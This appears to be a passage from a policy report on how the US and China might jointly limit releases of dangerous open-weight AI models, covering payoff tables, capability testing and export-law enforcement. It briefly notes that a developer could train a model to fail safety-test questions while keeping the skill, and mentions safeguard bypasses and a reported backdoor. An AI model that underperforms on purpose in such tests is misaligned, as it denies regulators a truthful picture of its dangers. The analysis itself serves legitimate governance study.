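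If a limit's baseline is whatever people can download today, each release raises the baseline for the next one, and small increases can add up without anyone judging the total. Some companies avoid this by fixing a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a biology threshold that compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A Chinese release in 2026 cannot make a model look less dangerous on either measure, though it can change what the company does about the danger.

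### Company policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks.

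OpenAI probably could not use the clause to justify answering a dangerous open release with another one. Users can strip the safeguards from both sets of weights, so OpenAI would struggle to show that its own release was more protective. It could more easily justify loosening the refusals of a closed model, because it could still monitor and block users.

The first version of Anthropic's policy made a firmer promise, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

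Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its current promises for its most capable models therefore depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
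- If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. These commitments don't concern open weights, since Anthropic keeps its leading models closed. But two governments could make a promise similar to the second one, with each blocking dangerous releases as long as it had strong evidence that the other was doing the same.

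### How a relative limit moves

Suppose every model has a single capability score. Let *a* be the score of country A's best open model and *b* that of country B's, with both starting at 50.

Suppose only A adopts a parity ceiling, so that its developers must keep *a* ≤ *b*. B's developers publish a model that scores 60 after four months and one that scores 70 after eight. A's developers may match each score once B has reached it, so they can compete but not lead. The best open model in the world scores max(*a*, *b*) = *b* throughout, the same as if A had published nothing. If a model needs a score of 65 to break into hospital networks, A's ceiling does not delay that danger.

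Now suppose both countries agree to stay at or below the higher of the two scores, *m* = max(*a*, *b*). A developer may publish a model with score *x* only if *x* ≤ *m*. After the release, the best open score is

max(*m*, *x*) = *m*,

so it has not changed. The same is true of every later release. The country that is behind can catch up, but neither can move ahead. An agreement that sounds like a mild promise not to outdo each other would freeze open models at the level they had reached on the day it took effect, even if that level was harmless.

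The freeze would last until stronger weights reached the public in some other way, such as a leak, a breach or a release in a third country. If those weights score *s*, the new permitted level is

*m*′ = max(*m*, *s*).

If a French company publishes a model that scores 58, developers in A and B may then publish models that score up to 58. The limit can rise, but it cannot fall while copies of the model that raised it remain in circulation. The abandoned AI diffusion rule would have worked the same way, because it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

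The ratchet also rewards cheating. If a developer in B breaks the agreement by publishing a model that scores 58, B's other developers may lawfully do the same. The two governments could refuse to count breaches, but this would impose the pointless restraint that a relative limit is meant to avoid, because A's developers would have to stop at 50 while everyone else was downloading the model that scored 58.

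Even if both countries comply, measurement error could push the level up. If testers treat models within 2 points of each other as equal, and each new release becomes the next reference, ten releases could raise the best open score from 50 to 70. The two countries could prevent this by comparing every model with the original reference.

A single score also hides differences between skills, but a rule that compared each skill separately could permit a combination of skills that no published model has. If one published model scored 60 at hacking and 40 at biology, and another scored 40 and 60, the rule would permit a model that scored 60 at both.

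The two countries could avoid freezing harmless models by adding a fixed danger threshold *D* and permitting any release with *x* ≤ max(*D*, *m*). With *D* at 65 and *m* at 50, developers could publish anything up to 65. Above that, they could only match what was already public, so the ratchet would still operate among dangerous models. The commentary on the July report argues that officials may consider whether a capability is already available worldwide when deciding how closely to examine a model, but must still judge whether the model is dangerous. On that view, *D* should stay in force even after another developer exceeds it, and a rival's release would at most speed up the review of models below *D*.

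### The choice as a payoff table

A government's willingness to restrain its developers depends on what it expects the other government to do. Suppose each must either keep models above a danger threshold private ("restrain") or let developers publish them ("release"). The following values are invented for illustration:

- One dangerous open model does 4 points of harm to each country, whoever published it. A second adds 1 point, its marginal risk.
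- A country that restrains while its rival releases loses 2 points of users and influence.
- If both release, each gains 1 point of reach.
- A country that releases alone gains 6 points.

Each country scores 0 if both restrain and 1 − 4 − 1 = −4 if both release. If only one releases, it scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the other scores −2 − 4 = −6. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B releases |
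|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A releases | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by releasing whether B holds back (2 instead of 0) or releases (−4 instead of −6). The same is true for B, so both release and each gets −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking it.

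Repetition can help sustain restraint, since the governments face the choice again with each generation of models. If one release ends the agreement for good, a government that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 4 in every later generation. Restraint is then in the interest of any government that gives each generation at least a third as much weight as the one before it.

If the gain from releasing alone falls from 6 points to 3, a country that releases alone scores 3 − 4 = −1.

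| | B restrains | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

This is an assurance problem. Each country now prefers to restrain if the other does, but still prefers to release if the other releases. Mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether each country trusts the other to restrain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is −6(1 − *p*) from restraining and −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from releasing, so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Evidence that raised A's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore change its decision, whereas in the one-off prisoner's dilemma A would release even if it were certain that B would restrain.

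The game changes when the gain from releasing alone falls below the harm, which is 4 points here.

### Which game fits each country

The United States seems to gain fairly little from releasing weights alone. Its leading developers mostly sell access to closed models, and a mutual limit would hold back their cheapest competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of such models.

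Other American companies see more to gain from openness. In a letter from summer 2026, Microsoft (2026) argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. Nvidia's chief executive praised "excellent" Chinese models, and a group of start-ups asked the White House not to restrict them, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The administration seems to have listened to these companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration appeared to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

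The assurance problem seems to describe the American position better. The reported idea of a Chinese reference line also fits it, since a government that wants to match China's releases but is less interested in going beyond them is responding to what its rival does. But one anonymous report is weak evidence for this.

Chinese developers gain much more from publishing. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a product director at Z.ai as saying that it is "necessary to be open right now" for people to use the company's models. Open weights can also make up for a shortage of computers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity,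 according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve.

These gains suggest that China faces a prisoner's dilemma, or a situation less favourable to a deal. If China gained 6 points of reach instead of 1 when both countries released weights, it would score 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. It would then prefer both countries releasing to both holding back, so an American promise to hold back would not be enough to make it sign.

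If even one country faces a prisoner's dilemma, both end up worse off than if both had held back. If A has the assurance payoffs and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will release model weights regardless of what A does, and A, expecting this, will release too. But a penalty of slightly more than 2 points for releasing would make B hold back, and A would then hold back too.

China's payoffs may also shift as open models become more dangerous. If the harm from a dangerous release rose from 4 points to 7, a country that gained 6 by releasing alone would score −1, and its prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance problem. Uren similarly doubts that Beijing will stay comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove, and he predicted in July that the steady flow of highly capable open models was coming to an end. It had not ended by November, when Moonshot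 published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The tables treat each country as a single player, although companies make most release decisions. When Moonshot releases a model, it gains users and publicity, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, many of them abroad. A developer may therefore want to release a model even when its government would be better off if no developer did.

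## Joint and parallel testing

If a government will restrain its developers only when its rival does the same, it needs evidence of what the rival is doing. Under a limit based on capabilities, much of that evidence would come from tests. Developers already test their own models, but they also want to release them, so a rival government has little reason to trust their results. American and Chinese officials could test models together, test separately by an agreed method, have a third party do the testing, or test models after their release. Of these options, only testing after release happens regularly today, and it needs no agreement.

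### Four ways to arrange the tests

Suppose a Chinese developer has finished a model and wants to publish the weights in a month.

In joint testing, the developer notifies both governments. Their experts agree on the tasks, the software tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. They then run the tests together and see the same results before anyone uploads the weights. Neither government has to trust the other's report. However, each has to show the other its test questions, and the developer has to let a foreign government use an unreleased model. A worst-case test would require more access, because the testers would have to train the model further.

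Access to models is already contentious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper on the new official dialogue, notes that Chinese researchers consider access to a system essential for assessing its safety, while people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for sensitive American technology. A release limit would avoid part of the problem, since only models that a developer wanted to publish would need testing. But most of the strongest such models are Chinese, so Beijing would open its companies' models to American inspection and get little in return.

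In parallel testing, the two governments agree on a written method, and each applies it to its own developers' models with its own questions. They exchange results before release. Neither government has to share models or questions with the other, but each has to trust the other's results.

A third country or neutral body could also run the tests. Both governments would approve its methods, developers in both countries would give it access to their models, and it would report to both governments. Neither government would see the other's models or questions, but the testers' access would make them an obvious target for spies. Beijing would hardly consider Britain neutral, because Britain's AISI tests Chinese models together with CAISI. Singapore seems a better candidate, though it belongs to a testing network that includes the United States and excludes China. Xiao suggests a more modest role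 for third countries, as places where American and Chinese experts could meet and compare methods without endangering their future travel or academic exchanges.

Testing after release is the simplest arrangement, but it comes too late to prevent the release. Foreign testers download the weights, run the model on their own machines and decide what to publish. The developer discloses nothing new, and the testers can keep their questions secret.

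### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models in this way. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows why a government might want its own tests. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) placed it eight months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

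CAISI took two precautions that a shared test would also need. It committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But officials in Beijing would still have to trust the PortBench scores, because they cannot see the questions.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

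In July 2026, American and British testers examined a Chinese model before its weights came out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported.

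The testers used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

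| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the testers did not name the models.

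Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the American leaders, but it still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are cheap, since AISI estimated that a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences.

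UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests on the hosted version, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure those models' full ability, but reported no attempt to make K3 more dangerous through further training. They also set no pass mark for deciding whether Moonshot should publish.

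It is unclear whether the results influenced Beijing. Graham Webster cites them in Tech Policy Press while discussing why the threat of cyberattacks had not yet led Chinese officials to stop open releases.

The episode suggests a simple way to test models before release. When a developer sells access to a model before publishing its weights, foreign testers can examine it without anyone's permission. Moonshot left a similar gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). This gave outsiders up to eleven days to check Moonshot's claim that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. The two governments could make such a waiting period compulsory, although a worst-case test would need more than ordinary customer access.

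### Chinese tests of open models

Chinese institutions also test open models but disclose less. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, assessed 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for risks in writing code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, points out that CAICT leaves the names out of most of its results. Companies could volunteer for a new round in June and July 2026, after which CAICT planned to award certificates and publish results.

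A test of this kind could become the Chinese half of a parallel scheme, but it does not yet measure quite the same dangers. In another test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes they examined in DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that they labelled this a new content security risk. Chinese AI rules have focused heavily on controlling content, whereas a release limit would need a much narrower test aimed at weapons and cyberattacks.

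China's government has begun to pay more attention to cyber testing. In May 2026 its national computer emergency team announced an initiative to test AI for cybersecurity, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

Chinese officials have examined American AI as well. The China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. Xiao cites this as one sign of growing distrust between the two countries. Each side can easily dismiss the other's safety findings as a commercial attack, and Chinese readers may see CAISI's unflattering evaluations of Chinese models that way.

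### Joint exercises without China

Other governments have more practice at testing together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

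NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that in the network's pilot exercise, members tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company) and Britain's Inspect, then compared how differences in method had affected the results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It included tasks in Mandarin, but no Chinese institution took part in any of the three exercises. The published lists of participants for the second and third don't include the United States either.

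In the agent exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants used existing public tests for hacking and concealed the models' names, because they were more interested in the method than in the scores. Their results show how much two honest testers could disagree about the same model.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model solved 67.5% of a set of hacking puzzles with the standard instructions and 62% when testers asked it to reason in a different way. A limit of 65% would have blocked release of the model's weights based on the first result but allowed it based on the second. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the same model's average score by about 39%. Another model solved 45 of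 the 79 puzzles on some attempts but failed them on others. Five attempts were enough to get a stable average, and ten added little.

Parallel testing would therefore need a very detailed method. But the network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always grading answers in the same way but sometimes letting the instructions vary, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A Chinese and an American tester could both follow that advice and still get different scores.

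The guide covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out agent tests, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. A limit on dangerous releases would depend heavily on these tests, and even governments that have worked together since 2024 have not yet agreed on a common guide to them.

### Why good tests are hard to share

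A good biology test covers the steps at which an amateur would fail, so the questions alone could help someone plan an attack. A good hacking test reveals which weaknesses and techniques the testers know about. American and Chinese security agencies would be reluctant to share either kind of test with each other.

The United States already keeps some of its AI testing secret. Under a June 2026 executive order, security agencies are to measure the hacking abilities of new models against a classified benchmark, because publishing the thresholds could reveal information about American cyber operations. American officials therefore could not tell their Chinese counterparts the thresholds or show them the test questions. Asia Society adds that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to see whether they could help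 someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons.

Sharing the questions would also make the test less reliable. Developers usually train on test questions to raise their scores, but a developer facing a release limit wants a low score. A company that had the questions could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill, so the model would pass the safety test but still be just as useful to a criminal.

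### Shared methods and private questions

The two governments could agree on a testing method but keep their test questions secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends a similar approach, called "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold weapons and cyber datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

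Separate question sets create a new problem, because one may be harder than the other. Both governments could measure the difference by testing the same older open model. CAISI already uses a statistical model that shows how this would work. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the probability *p* of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so the odds of a correct answer are

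*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(θ − δ).

To keep the example simple, let every American question have difficulty δ₁ and every Chinese question have difficulty δ₂. Dividing a model's odds on the American set by its odds on the Chinese set gives

e^(θ − δ₁) / e^(θ − δ₂) = e^(δ₂ − δ₁).

The model's ability has cancelled out, so the ratio should be the same for every model. Suppose an old public model gets 60% on the American set (odds of 1.5) and 40% on the Chinese set (odds of 0.67). The ratio is 2.25. If Chinese testers then report that a new model got 50% on their set (odds of 1), American officials can expect odds of 2.25 on their own set, or a score of about 69%. They can compare that score with their own limit without seeing the new model or any of the Chinese questions.

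The conversion works only if both question sets test the same skill. Real sets mix easy and hard questions, so the governments would need several old models to get a reliable ratio. The conversion would also fail if a developer had trained its new model on its own government's questions.

Governments that did not want to exchange scores could share only whether a model passed or failed. This would reveal much less, but over time it would still show roughly where each government's limit was. If the United States passed one well-known model and failed a slightly better one, Chinese testers could run both and conclude that the American limit lay between them. A pass without a score also gives the other government nothing to examine if it suspects a lie.

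### Checking a pass after release

Public weights partly solve that problem. Loke and Casper noted in The Wire China that anyone can inspect an open model. This doesn't help before release, but it makes a false pass risky because the other government could discover it. If Chinese testers wrongly passed a model and its developer published it, CAISI could download the weights the same day and run its own private tests. If they failed a model, the weights would stay private and CAISI could not check the result, but that result would matter less to the US, and a release limit would not require CAISI to check it.

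A bad result would not prove cheating, because scores vary a lot with instructions and settings. The governments would have to agree in advance how large a discrepancy was suspicious.

Testing the largest models is also too expensive for most people. Running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Tech Policy Press, and a worst-case test adds the cost of further training. Governments, companies and well-funded laboratories would therefore do most of the checking. Even they may not measure a model's full capabilities. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

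### Who can test and who can decide

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test advanced models mostly cannot stop a release, and the agencies with power over security or industry mostly lack the specialists to test a model.

CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government and has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or block its release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, though its assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the next month.

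China has set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. When Carnegie Endowment researchers studied it in 2025, its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it did not seem equipped to test models independently. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

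The table draws on Asia Society's account to show which bodies a testing agreement would probably have to involve.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others in CnAISDA |
| Test knowledge of nuclear weapons in secret | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | No clear counterpart |
| Judge cyber and intelligence risks | National Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
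| Approve or stop a release | No settled owner | Cyberspace Administration for AI services; authority otherwise divided |
| Negotiate | Treasury, State Department | Foreign Ministry, MOFCOM |

Diplomats and White House staff ran the 2024 Geneva talks, which involved almost none of the testers. The channel did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of technical capacity and authority among those running it, though the change of president may be enough to explain it. A testing agreement would need people who can interpret test results and others who can order a company to delay a release. Asia Society hopes the new dialogue will push Beijing to give a smaller group of CnAISDA's members the power and resources to test advanced models. CAISI's staff would then have a clear counterpart, though they would still need another agency to act on a failed test.

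## How a shared limit could be enforced

If a model fails a test, someone still has to stop the company from publishing its weights. Before the upload, the company controls every complete copy, and its government can order it to wait. During the upload, a hosting site can refuse the files. Afterwards, the government can only punish the company and make the model harder to find.

China now requires developers to register some models before releasing them, though it plans to license open releases automatically. The United States forced a closed model off the market within hours in June 2026, but its export rules largely exempt anything a developer publishes.

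### China's talks with developers

Three unnamed people told Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings in the month before 8 July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

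Two of the sources said officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. Beijing also wanted to keep Chinese AI technology in China. These motives differ from the worry that a criminal will download a Chinese model, but they could lead to the same rule, because a company cannot publish weights only for Chinese users.

Reuters also described a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China. This restriction would amount to a release threshold, but the government has not adopted it.

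### The registration duty

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry published their draft export catalogue, with its numerical tests for large models. They also imposed a duty that took effect the same day, under MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026). Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register on a government website before it exports any technology on the draft list. This applies if the company

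- transfers ownership of the technology abroad,
- licenses technology in China for use abroad,
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, or
- receives a notice from MOFCOM telling it to register.

The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It must give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

An open release fits this form badly because the recipient is anyone with an internet connection and the price is zero. The duty to register still seems to apply, since publishing weights under an open licence lets people abroad use them. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026)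 ("MiniMax completes export registration for open release and overseas licensing").

On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore took them six days at most. MiniMax also registered forthcoming models, which gave the Chinese government the advance notice that a mutual release threshold would need.

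But the main text of the announcement sets no safety test, waiting period or penalty. For now, officials learn from registration what a company intends to export and have no stated ground for refusing.

### What the proposed licences would change

Once the catalogue is final, companies will need licences for restricted technologies. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has told journalists how it would treat the main ways of offering a restricted model abroad.

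| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's own servers | Licence required |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

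This would put the stricter control on the less risky release, since a company might need an ordinary licence to install a model for one foreign hospital but would get an automatic one to publish it for everybody. The ministry wants to encourage open source, and says companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they report.

The exemption for public technology would not cover a new model, because nobody has published it yet. It is less clear what counts as new. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, which was already public, and officials would have to decide whether the extra training made GLM-5.3 a different technology. If a company published a model without a licence, it might face punishment, but the weights would then be public, and other people could argue that the exemption left them free to share the weights.

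The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The ban would create a capability threshold for Chinese releases if officials applied it to general models with these skills, but would hardly affect open models if they applied it only to specialised tools. In its answers, MOFCOM does not settle how broadly the ban would apply or explain whether officials could refuse an automatic licence.

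The rules seem to have reassured Chinese companies. In Ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad"), the founder of one start-up said that smaller developers had previously had to guess what was allowed. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is allowing the flow of open models while making clear that it can stop it. To turn the procedure into a release threshold, MOFCOM would have to license only models that passed a test.

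### The American order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). The department had threatened criminal charges, PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

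The dispute began when a researcher, reportedly at Amazon, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration considered the result a potential cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and also worked on models that had been on sale for months. Two weeks later, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the export restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

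The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This is fast because the department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. But the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, since the user never receives the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made the same argument.

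In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market think tank R Street called the order compulsory preclearance with no published criteria. The administration has also used informal pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE. Such pressure can delay a release, but Beijing could hardly rely on it as a commitment, because a company might refuse or a new administration might stop asking.

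### Why publishing weights escapes export law

Export law applies more naturally to weights than to online access because, as Rozenshtein argues, weights are the technology itself. The US Commerce Department could therefore probably stop Anthropic from sending a copy of Mythos 5 to a company in Beijing.

Publishing the weights for everyone can take them outside the export rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the rules do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, a guide from SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford.

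The government might argue that the upload itself needs a licence because the weights are still private when it begins. But according to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal, because the rules do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A court might not apply an old answer about a paper to the weights of a dangerous model, but a developer would certainly cite it.

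The Commerce Department would also have to decide which models to control, because its control list has had no entry for model weights since the Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule. Even that rule exempted open weights. Reddie attributes the exemption to the fact that a model cannot be contained once it is published, but that reasoning does not apply to the first upload.

The department wrote the exemption for published material and could narrow it. It has already done so for files for 3D-printing guns, which remain under export control even when someone posts them online. Sanctions law would be a weaker basis, because Congress has barred presidents from using it to control "informational materials".

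### Free speech and what Congress would have to add

A developer could still challenge a narrower exemption on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. The digital rights group EFF opposes controls on access to AI models and compares them to the export rules for encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In the best-known challenge to those rules, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the government could not require the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his encryption code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the judges could settle the question.

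Weights may have less protection than Bernstein's code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also says the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. But it classifies a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication, and American courts are very suspicious of these. A law that covered only the weights, and left the developer free to publish its code and research papers, would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

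Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for controlling frontier models. He notes that Amodei had called, days before the June order, for a government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. To carry out a mutual release threshold, Congress would have to

- require permission to publish weights above the threshold, despite the exemption for published material,
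- define the threshold and choose an agency to make the decision,
- give that agency a deadline and the developer a quick appeal to a court, and
- set penalties and allow officials to share enough evidence with Beijing to show that they enforce the rule.

The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill would strengthen future orders like the one to Anthropic, but it would do little about weights that a developer publishes.

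### Checks by hosting sites

MacCarthy's certification plan would require sites such as Hugging Face to refuse uploads of foreign open models that lack a certificate. A site could automate this check for exact copies of audited models. The auditor would record each model's hash, a short code computed from its files, and the site would compute the hash of each upload and look for it in the auditor's records.

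Modified copies are harder to check, because changing one number in the weights changes the hash. People often compress open models or adapt them to new tasks, and each version would look like an unknown model. The site could refuse them all, which would block many harmless projects, or accept them based on the original's certificate, which would let in versions that nobody had tested. A list of forbidden hashes would be even easier to evade, since an uploader could change a single number.

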